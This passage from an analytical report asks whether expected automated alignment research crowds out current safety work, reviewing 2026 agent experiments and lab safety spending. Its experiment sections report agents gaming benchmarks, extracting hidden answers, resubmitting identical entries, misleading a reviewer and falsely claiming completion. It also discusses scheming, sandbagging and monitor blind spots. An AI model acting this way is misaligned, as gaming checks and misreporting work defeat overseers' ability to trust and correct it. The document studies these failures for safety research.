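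The case studies, all European, show clearly how a promise could cause delay, but they can't show how much delay it caused. Denmark's farmers might have defeated tougher emission rules even if no one had heard of biochar, in which case the promise would have changed their argument but not the outcome. The collection often refers to "risks" and "potential" deterrence, and in the British biochar case, a lack of agreed standards has so far prevented a substantial market in credits from developing.

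Markusson and colleagues reply that deterrence is part of the whole system, so researchers cannot easily isolate it as evidence. Removal, lobbying and dependence on fossil fuels do reinforce one another, much as competition and a promised remedy did in the model of an AI race. But the difficulty of isolating deterrence also makes it easy to blame removal for delay that would have happened anyway. Markusson and colleagues themselves call for research on how much deterrence matters relative to other causes of climate inaction, an estimate that is still missing.

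A comparison over time could supply part of the missing evidence. If a government had drafted a specific rule and then weakened it, citing new hopes for removal, the draft would be a rough guide to E₀. Researchers could also compare similar industries in countries where those hopes arose at different times. Until someone makes such comparisons, the record supports only the conclusion that a promise of removal probably has little effect on most companies' behaviour, but can help an industry with much to lose when regulation is under discussion.

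### Separate targets

The most common proposal for preventing such delay is to set separate targets for emission cuts and removal. Markusson and colleagues argue in *Beyond 'doing both'* that this would make climate plans more transparent and expose assumptions about which industries will keep polluting.

Suppose a country that emits 100 million tonnes a year promises to cut net emissions to 40 million by 2040. With a single net target, it might plan to emit 60 million and remove 20 million. If the removal fails, it is 20 million tonnes over its promise. With separate targets, it might require emissions to fall to 45 million and removal to reach 5 million. If the removal fails, it is only 5 million tonnes over.

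But the protection here comes mostly from setting the emissions limit at 45 million tonnes instead of 60. A government that is too optimistic about removal could write separate targets into law, 60 for emissions and 20 for removal, and be no better off. Separate targets do prevent later swaps, because once the limit of 45 is law, a minister cannot let emissions rise to 50 by announcing another 5 million tonnes of removal. They also let voters and critics see how much the plan relies on removal, which may make an overoptimistic choice harder to defend.

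There is little evidence on how well this works in practice. Ampah and colleagues say only that separate mandates "could help", and Markusson and colleagues do not test the idea. The earlier modelling suggests that the extra cost would be limited, but it assumes that targets are met, so it cannot show whether governments would meet them. In *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions*, Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce (2023) noted that much of the literature remained theoretical, and aimed to give countries and companies practical suggestions.

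The evidence from company emission targets is indirect. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets a widely used voluntary standard, does not let companies count carbon credits towards their targets, but it does let them count renewable electricity certificates. Stolz and Probst found no sign that companies with more credits cut emissions less. They also cite a study by Ascui and colleagues in which companies that used the certificates tended to increase their emissions, without improving their energy efficiency, compared with companies that did not. These findings are consistent with a substitute displacing real cuts mainly when it counts towards the same target. However, the two studies covered different companies, and a fast-growing company may both emit more and need more certificates.

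A protected interpretability budget at an AI developer would have the same weakness as separate climate targets, because directors who expect too much from automation would probably set the budget too low.

### Carbon removal and automated alignment compared

The evidence from carbon applies only partly to AI because the two situations differ in ways that affect how likely crowding out is.

Thousands of companies and nearly two hundred governments make decisions about emissions, and outside rules constrain many of them. An airline that trusts in carbon removal still has to buy European emission allowances. At an AI developer, a few executives set the safety budget while also building the AI they expect to solve alignment later, which they hope to sell. They face no charge comparable to an emission allowance when they leave safety work undone. The promise of a later solution is therefore more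 likely to displace current safety work, because an exaggerated promise has to persuade only a few people and no outside charge limits its effect. The companies without board oversight that relied on poor credits are a warning. However, executives at AI developers understand their proposed solution far better than most airline managers understand forestry, which should reduce the risk somewhat.

A company can subtract carbon removals from its emissions, both measured in tonnes, and declare that it has met its target. Safety work has no such unit, which makes formal substitution less likely but exaggeration harder to catch. A carbon registry can at least record how many credits a company has used, and a rating agency can judge their quality. If Northgate's directors say that automated research has made up for a team they closed, outsiders have no agreed measure for checking the claim. On balance,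 the lack of a unit probably makes crowding out somewhat less likely, but a larger share of any that occurs will be excess.

The wait for AI is also much shorter than the wait for carbon removal. Politicians who count on carbon removal in 2050 or 2070 will have left office before anyone finds out whether it worked. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028, about 15 months away, and most people who postpone work because of it will still be in their jobs. They can expect to answer for a failure, which should make them more careful. But a short wait also makes postponement more attractive, because little seems lost by delaying work that AI may soon do much faster. Crowding out is therefore more likely when the wait is short, though more of it will probably be justified. The main danger is that the date keeps moving, and a team that would never agree to wait ten years might end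 up doing so a year at a time.

The largest difference is that an AI system capable of expert alignment research would probably be dangerous itself, whereas building a machine that removes carbon doesn't in itself make the climate problem much harder. A developer needs good oversight before it can safely use such a system, so expecting AI help should be less likely to crowd out oversight work than expecting carbon removal is to crowd out emission cuts, as long as the developer takes the danger seriously. But the need for safety work also grows as such a system gets closer, so a developer could fall further behind without cutting its safety work.

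## What automated alignment research can do now and what it needs from people

Whether a developer should leave safety work to AI depends on how likely AI is to become able to help and on whether it would need the postponed work to do so. Two experiments Anthropic published in 2026 are the best evidence so far.

### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

Researchers can study a small version of the problem of supervising AI smarter than people by having a weak language model teach a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The copies had to find ways for a small model to train one about eight times its size without holding it back. The score was

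performance gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

where the best possible result is what the larger model achieves when it learns from correct answers.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached 0.23 on a test of judging which chatbot answers people prefer. The nine agents then worked for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $22 an hour, including computing power. The agents could submit entries as often as they liked, so they were partly practicing on the test itself, and 0.97 probably overstates how good the best method is.

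The methods did not always work on other tasks and models. Anthropic reports that the best one scored 0.94 on checking maths and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. The team also used Anthropic's production training system to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4. That method had scored 0.78 in earlier tests, but the gain on Claude Sonnet 4 was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that this was because they used a simple version of the method, but they also say that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

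The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and had the student choose that answer and ignore its teacher. On the coding test, agents ran the programs to see which worked. They also extracted hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

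### Ten failures with established tests

In August, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten alignment failures. Besides deception, these included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking and reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing what the user wants). The others were hallucination, social bias, privacy violations and concealing uncertainty.

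For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to retrain a small model, sharing a survey of the literature and their results. They described each method in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. A monitor, which was also Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate program then scored the retrained model on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. For each benchmark it calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed:

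gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average is 53%. This made it hard to score well by mastering a single test. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

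The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced the failures in almost every test with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. But when agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

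### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic illustrates the result with deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the 20% is an average over six researchers. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person must have come much closer to Claude's result. The researchers had no chance to test and improve their ideas, while the agents scored roughly 150 methods for each failure. Because the scores are noisy, the best of them will be partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison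 of ability.

It is more informative about cost. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, excluding processors. One person working for eight hours at $150 an hour costs $1,200. A developer with a good test for a known failure can buy a long automated search for about the price of one person's working day. That could easily justify postponing a human search for the same kind of fix until such agents are available.

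The agents may not need people to choose a direction for that search. Thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as thirty that began without one. In the April experiment, giving each agent a different starting point, even a vague one, had helped a lot.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model can help align its successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

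This is a stronger result than the failed transfer to Sonnet 4 in the spring, but it does not mean that Sonnet did nine-tenths of Anthropic's alignment work. The early version had already received some training with alignment data, and the score covered only the ten failures. Sonnet was also trying to raise the Petri score directly, whereas the main experiment had used Petri as a separate test. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a production model might well undergo.

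### Cheating that the monitor found

Another monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read the records of all 1,601 methods from the main experiment and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases fit more than one category. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported.

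The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the monitor and the agents were the same model and might share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models might not.

### How honest agents could still mislead

In both experiments, a program could score the result. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are concerned with research that has no such score. They argue that agents with no wish to sabotage anything could still lead a developer to release a dangerous system:

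1. Nobody can directly measure the chance that a new AI is scheming, because nobody can safely give it a real opportunity to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to measure substitutes, such as honesty in tests, and judge what these imply.
2. Someone then has to combine many such results into one estimate, although they share assumptions and methods.
3. People are systematically bad at both kinds of judgement. Agents that learn from human approval will therefore make errors, especially ones that people fail to notice.
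4. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, an error might come to light only after the developer has released a misaligned AI.

To illustrate the second step, suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a model is scheming and receives ten reassuring papers. Each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same untested theory of how models behave, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, even though none contains an error. The chance of scheming would then be about 33%.

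Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI's mistakes would be harder to catch. Training for approval favours errors that look right to reviewers. Agents make strange mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test see that it is being tested. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Reviewers have far more research to read, and some of it may eventually rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

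Current models misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues note that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts. These errors are fairly easy to catch because anyone can run the code, but a mistaken judgement about what an honesty test implies is much harder to expose.

### What the August experiment answers

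Chen and colleagues say they chose their problem partly to avoid this argument. They used benchmarks to judge whether a fix worked, so an agent gained nothing by writing persuasively. The hidden benchmarks and Petri tests also make it unlikely that the gains were merely an artefact of the scores the agents could see. For this kind of research, Chen and colleagues have a good answer to the worry about persuasive errors, and a partial answer to the worry about volume, since each method came with a short paper and an automated check of its code.

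The judgements that most concern Bowkis and colleagues fell outside the agents' work. Before the agents started, people decided that these benchmarks were good measures of deception or power seeking, and the single-benchmark result shows how much depends on such choices. Afterwards, nobody had to work out from the scores whether a model was safe to release. Failures that are new, or too rare to show up in tests, have no benchmark.

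The August results support Bowkis and colleagues on correlated errors. Of the methods proposed for sycophancy, 98% used one published technique, and 95% of those for power seeking belonged to one family of training methods. This similarity did no harm when a benchmark could expose a bad method, but without a benchmark, many reports that agree might be little better evidence than a single report.

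### Runs without a reliable score

In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, came closer to testing the argument. The team describes three runs in which four to six Claude agents produced up to a couple of hundred submissions each.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model sets of invented concepts. The researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had done valuable work. The team then questioned copies of the agents about what they were doing at various points in the run. One agent had been optimizing directly for the test it was supposed to leave for the end. Another had submitted more than ten nearly identical entries in the hope that one would score well by chance.

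In the worst run, the agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post, and AI judges scored the drafts. The agents found that the judges had scored the same content 3.0 one time and 5.75 another, so they repeatedly resubmitted identical text. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers told the agents to try new things, but the agents soon went back to resubmitting. The researchers had asked them to argue for a fixed conclusion, which may have encouraged this behaviour.

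Agents can sometimes design the measure themselves. In the most successful run, they had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the top score almost at once, so they designed harder tests and found a method that worked. A second run was similar. If agents can do this regularly, people may not need to design measures for much longer. But people still had to confirm that the result was correct, and by then the agents were describing their work in jargon that outsiders could barely follow.

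Three runs are too few to show how often any of this happens. Still, a person who knew the task well missed the cheating in one run and dismissed a rerun of the blog task even though the agents had done some useful work in it. The repeat runs also converged on the same strategies and faults, even after the team switched to a different Claude model. Both observations fit what Bowkis and colleagues predict.

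### Will AI trained on poor research only repeat it?

A broader objection is that developers cannot train AI to do research they don't know how to do themselves. *Training AI to do alignment research* (Clymer, 2025) attributes this "garbage-in, garbage-out" worry to the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth. If people cannot tell good alignment research from bad, they will reward whatever resembles their own mistakes. According to *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Wentworth thinks disaster is more likely to come from this kind of plausible but poor work, known as slop, than from scheming.

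Clymer replies that people can reward good habits of inquiry without knowing the answers. They could set questions on which graders have no strong opinions, such as how a student loan policy will affect university enrolment, and score how well an agent weighs evidence and identifies what is uncertain. The developer would then test whether the habits carry over to harder questions, for instance by withholding recent alignment research from the agent's training and seeing how much of it the agent rediscovers. The approach depends on the agents making an honest effort, and Clymer says research is still needed to establish that they are.

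One critic answered that training an AI to look careful will produce work that looks careful. Graders would need time and expertise to tell whether the work is actually careful, so the original problem returns. Clymer's test on withheld research is a good but limited response. Agreement with known results is hard to fake, but the test would not show whether agents report honestly on questions nobody has answered yet.

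The August experiment disproves the crude form of the objection. The agents could not copy a stronger model, and most of their methods trained the small models on those models' own outputs, yet the results beat every human proposal. Search can take an agent well beyond its teachers when there is a good test, but the objection still stands for questions that lack one.

In the discussion below Clymer's post, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI does not need good ideas of its own to be useful. He suggested that agents able to carry out week-long machine learning tasks might make safety work five to ten times faster. His critic doubted that such tasks make up enough of the work. Even if AI did them instantly, they would have to make up at least 90% of the work for a tenfold speed-up, because the rest would still take as long as before.

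The same critic made one of the few direct allegations of crowding out. The critic wrote that most alignment researchers in the effective altruism community had given up trying to understand how to build a safe AI of limited scope, apparently because they expected AI to do alignment work later. The critic opposed the plan and was reporting an impression from conversations, and the researchers might instead have left because the work was making little progress. But if the critic was right, researchers cut back on theoretical work, where there is the least evidence that AI can replace them, so much of that cut would be excess crowding out.

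### How likely is the help to arrive?

Carlsmith sorts the main ways automated alignment research could fail into problems of evaluation, scheming and resources. He thinks developers have "a real shot" at avoiding all of these failures, but that any one of them is plausible.

Some kinds of research are harder to evaluate than others. The easiest to evaluate is work that, in Carlsmith's terms, makes a number go up, as in both Anthropic experiments. Ordinary empirical science is harder to evaluate, but people have a good record of doing it. Conceptual research is the hardest, because there is little to do except think about whether an argument is right. Carlsmith hopes that developers can automate empirical research first and use it to build better ways of evaluating the rest. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful, because existing methods of breaking a hard judgement into easier ones still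 leave some hard judgements and don't show how to combine evidence that shares assumptions.

Scheming would undermine even research that people can evaluate, because an agent could hold back its best method and submit a weaker one that still passes a hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems capable of expert alignment research may not be schemers, especially if they arrive soon and resemble today's models. Developers would still need a way to tell whether those systems are scheming.

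The resources Carlsmith has in mind include time, staff, computing power and examples of good alignment research. Such examples are scarce because the field is young. Time could become the tightest limit. In the August experiment, five agents could score 150 methods in two days because training took only half an hour. Some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. If each trial took three days, the same five agents would need three months for 150 trials. More agents could run more trials at once, but they would have fewer chances to learn from earlier results. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities for this reason.

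Automated alignment research includes several kinds of work, with different chances of success. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates empirical research, which involves running experiments, from conceptual research, which involves working out what to aim for and how to measure it. His third type is direct alignment work, which means making a particular AI system more aligned. Training an early version of Opus 4.8 was a small example of direct work.

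Empirical research is the safest part of alignment to expect AI to do. It requires nearly the same skills as research on making AI more capable, so companies will build AI with those skills whether or not they care about safety. They already have agents that can do part of the work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of research agents, concludes that they act more like engineers improving a product than like independent researchers, which is adequate for much of this work. In David Demitri Africa's middle scenario, developers will be able to delegate open-ended experimental work to AI by mid-2027, but not a full cycle of research. Conceptual research is much riskier to leave to AI because progress is so hard to verify, and tests of AI doing alignment research directly have so far covered only failures that researchers already know how to measure.

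### Oversight work that can wait, and work that cannot

Automation makes much routine oversight less urgent. AI can already read thousands of transcripts for known kinds of cheating, as the monitor did in August. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* also lists generating large sets of test questions, attacking a model with known techniques, and improving monitors by trying different prompts and training recipes. A developer risks little by postponing hiring for these jobs if it keeps enough people to check samples of the results and releases nothing in the meantime that depends on unfinished work.

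Designing the tests becomes more valuable because a good benchmark, which used to guide a few human projects, can now guide hundreds of automated ones. Cotton-Barratt counts this as conceptual work and says that the prospect of abundant automated experiments raises the priority of specifying better things to measure. The experiments support his view. Fixes generalised when agents trained against several benchmarks, but not when they trained against only one. Any flaw in the April scoring system was also exposed to nine agents that could keep searching for it.

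Chen and colleagues needed this kind of work to run their experiment. They had to validate the benchmarks, keep the hidden ones out of the agents' reach, and write rules for the monitor. In the earlier model of present and later work, later help that builds on present work raises present effort only if that help leaves enough of the problem unsolved. That condition seems to hold here, because new and rare failures still have no tests.

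Research on how well people judge AI's work also becomes more valuable. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent hide errors in a set of research papers and measuring how many a team can find with AI's help. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed a similar blind test on safety researchers, out of concern that early successes would breed complacency, but its author now thinks the plan would mostly not work in its original form. A developer should run some version of this test before relying on its staff to catch an automated researcher's mistakes, because the test would be of little use afterwards.

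### Interpretability work that can wait, and work that cannot

Much of applied interpretability is repeating a procedure once someone has worked out what to look for. Researchers label features (a model's internal concepts) by looking at the inputs that activate them, check how often the labels are wrong, and link features into circuits that carry out a task. According to the same post on automating safety work, AI will likely take over these steps, and people in the field already see this as the default. Africa puts the harder job of working out what a feature or circuit really represents among the open-ended technical tasks that come later.

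Automated alignment research has already built on interpretability research that people published. One of the best methods in the April experiment, with a score of 0.93, used a probe that searches a model's internal activity for signs of which answers are true. In August, agents working on jailbreaks edited the internal direction linked to refusing requests, and those working on sycophancy adjusted a model's internal activity to produce better training examples. In a single trial on sycophancy, taking away the agents' survey of earlier research cut the share of the gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. This is weak evidence that discoveries people make now could make later agents more productive.

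The strongest reason to continue developing tools that examine a model's internals is the possibility of scheming. Monitors caught the August cheats by reading code and written reasoning. If written reasoning becomes less revealing, these tools may be among the few ways to check whether an automated researcher is doing its best. People would have to show that the tools work before trusting the researcher, for example by testing them on models in which another team has planted a hidden flaw. Carlsmith thinks that if scheming can be ruled out, careful study of behaviour may be enough without much insight into a model's internals. The value of the tools therefore depends heavily on how likely scheming is.

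It is thus less certain that automation raises the value of current work in interpretability than in oversight. Both Anthropic experiments relied on good tests, not interpretability, to decide whether the agents' results were sound. A developer could reasonably stop hiring people to label features. In the invented case of Northgate, where the evidence supported closing 15 of 40 interpretability posts, those 15 should come from the teams that label features and repeat standard analyses. The people who invent new methods or test whether the methods can detect a model that hides its aims should keep their jobs.

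## What is known about safety spending at AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish their safety budgets, so outsiders cannot check whether the safety posts they are closing are ones that AI could soon fill. The best-documented case is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power, which it announced together with the team that was to build an automated alignment researcher. The evidence since then consists of one week of computing figures from Anthropic, a yearly count of papers and some grant announcements.

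### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in the same post. At the top, it wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it would spend this compute "over the next four years" on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

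Anyone who read only the first version would assume that the new team was going to get the processors. Under the second, OpenAI could count work on the problem by any team. Neither version set a pace. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article for Fortune, cites a person familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The person gave three possible readings, which differ a great deal. Suppose the processors that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of computing power a year:

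| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A fifth in total, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Leike, the team's co-leader, wrote that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). He also said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one. OpenAI had therefore added fewer people to its safety staff than the new team's size suggested.

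### What the team received

In May 2024, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20%. It got a share of the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra processors between reviews, managers routinely refused. According to these people, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

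The New Yorker later put the team's share of computing power at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to the newsletter Tech Brew. A share that small fits the first year under the slowest reading of OpenAI's pledge, so the company could have argued that most of the computing power was still to come, but it closed the team instead.

When US senators asked in 2024 whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, the company replied that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company. The longer version of the pledge partly supports this, since it mentions other teams. But it also reserves the computing power for aligning superintelligence, a much narrower purpose than safety work in general, and people in and around OpenAI had understood the pledge to be for the new team. If it was, OpenAI broke the pledge. The company has not published the figures that would show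 whether it kept the pledge on the broader reading.

The pledge has become much easier to honour as OpenAI's supply of processors has grown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's committed spending on computing power at about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### How the team ended

The team did produce research, including experiments published in December 2023 on supervising a strong model with a weak one. Anthropic gave the same problem to nine copies of Claude in 2026. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of processors held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

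Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Goldman (2024) reported that their work would become part of OpenAI's broader research. Disbanding the team may have been less of a loss than it sounds. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered the case for spreading safety researchers through the research organisation instead of keeping them in a separate team, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The closure alone is not enough to tell how many members stopped doing safety work.

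Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and the co-founder John Schulman. Some of this safety work moved to a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic in the month he resigned, and Kirchner is a co-author of the 2026 experiment in which Claude agents worked on ten alignment failures. Counting only OpenAI's safety staff would treat these moves as losses, although the researchers were still working on alignment.

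### A broken promise with no clear link to automation

The gap between what OpenAI promised and what the team received does not measure crowding out. If nobody had expected AI to help later, OpenAI would have had no plan for an automated alignment researcher and might have pledged nothing. Suppose OpenAI would have given this kind of research 1% of its computing power without that expectation, and actually gave 2%. It would have fallen 18 percentage points short of a 20% pledge, even though the expectation had doubled its effort.

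OpenAI's choice of which team to cut also makes trust in automated safety research an unlikely cause. A company that cut safety work because it expected to automate it would have reason to protect the team building the automated researcher, but OpenAI cut that team. The climate equivalent would be a government that counts on carbon removal but refuses to fund it.

People involved gave other reasons for the shortage. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said access to processors worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and staff forced the board to reinstate Altman. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI, so the team lost the one person influential enough to win arguments over its budget. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start, which would mean the dispute was not the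 whole explanation.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Leike in their reply that the company would now put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. They may have sincerely changed their minds about research, or this may have been a convenient description of a decision made for other reasons. They did not say that AI would do the abandoned work later.

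Some executives may have privately expected ordinary progress in AI to produce an automated alignment researcher without a special team. That belief would cause crowding out, but neither Leike nor Kahn's sources mention it.

### Computing power and money in 2026

The most useful recent figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which covers how much of the company's research is led by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took about 12%. The two shares may overlap, since AI can drive safety research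 too.

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, according to its October securities filing (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If all of that computing power had gone to research, and safety's share had been 6%, as in July, safety work would have used $336 million worth. The real figure must be well below that, because Anthropic also uses computing power to serve its customers. If half had gone to research, the figure would have been $168 million.

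Data from one week cannot show a trend, since safety's share might have been 3% or 12% a year earlier. Computing power also reflects some kinds of safety work better than others. Retraining a large model to be more honest takes many processors, while designing a test for deception may take very few.

Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It covers all research and development, so it can't be used to work out how much of the safety research Claude led. If safety were 6% of the work as well as 6% of the computing power, the total could have been 26% whether Claude led all of the safety research or none of it. An increase in AI-led safety research would be a sign that AI is already replacing or extending human effort on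 safety, while an increase confined to capability research would mean that safety was falling behind.

Cash probably doesn't limit Anthropic's safety work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, puts the company's cash on hand at $131 billion. A thousand more safety researchers, at an assumed $1 million each, would use less than 1% of that a year. Suitable people and processors are much harder to find than cash. Anthropic told investors that the market for computing power is intensely competitive, and it has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing power and infrastructure.

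OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its $50 billion goes to safety. Its closest figure is the 20% overhead for monitoring, a running cost of using AI agents rather than a research budget. Google DeepMind has disclosed neither a total for computing power nor the share that goes to safety.

### Staff and publications

In a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, the Future of Life Institute asked each company roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on its safety teams. The published answers include no number for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported more than ten people on a team that works mainly on the safety of current products.

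OpenAI and Anthropic described their teams without saying how large they were. OpenAI listed groups for interpretability, oversight and control, and automating alignment, among others. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, safeguards, and a team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models. The answers show that both companies still do the two kinds of work most relevant here, but not how many people work on each.

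Published research is easier to count than safety spending. The Future of Life Institute extended researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's list of papers that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from AI. The list leaves out capabilities research, papers on hallucination and the safety documents that accompany new models.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
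| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 22 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 34 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| 2026, to the end of May | 8 | 5 | 7 | 20 |

If the companies kept up their early 2026 pace all year, they would publish 48 safety papers, more than in any earlier year. Their combined output has therefore risen while they have talked more about automation. Google DeepMind's output fell by about a third between 2023 and 2025, but it published almost as many papers in the first five months of 2026 as in all of 2025. OpenAI published more papers in the year it closed its Superalignment team than in any other, though papers often appear months after the work is done.

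A count of papers is a crude measure of effort. A small experiment and a two-year project both count as one, and AI help with coding and writing may let the same staff publish more. The Institute's researchers took over the list after July 2025 and may have chosen papers differently. OpenAI started a blog for safety research in progress in December 2025, and some results may now appear there instead of in papers. The totals do not separate oversight from interpretability or show what share of each company's research the safety papers represent.

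The clearest change within interpretability came at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, its team announced that it was moving away from an ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer the neural networks behind modern AI and towards more practical work that it could measure on substitute tasks. The team cited new opportunities created by rapid AI progress and the mixed record of interpretability research. It had also learned that understanding a model only partly could still be useful, for example in drawing out a secret goal. Google DeepMind did not say whether the size of the team also changed.

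Here is what the developers' figures look like side by side:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing power | About $50 billion committed for 2026 | $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Safety's share | Undisclosed; about 1–2% reported for one team in 2023–24 | About 6% of research computing, 13–20 July 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Total safety staff | Undisclosed; about 25 left on one team in May 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
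| Money spent on safety | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Oversight and interpretability | Named groups, sizes undisclosed | Named teams, sizes undisclosed | Interpretability team changed direction in December 2025, size undisclosed |

### Money for researchers outside the companies

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has made the largest recent promise, committing $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 it said it would invest at least $1 billion of this within a year, with AI resilience as a core area. According to OpenAI's answers in the survey, AI resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. It also covers much else, and OpenAI did not say how much would go to alignment, so the amount guaranteed for alignment that year is unknown, but at most $1 billion.

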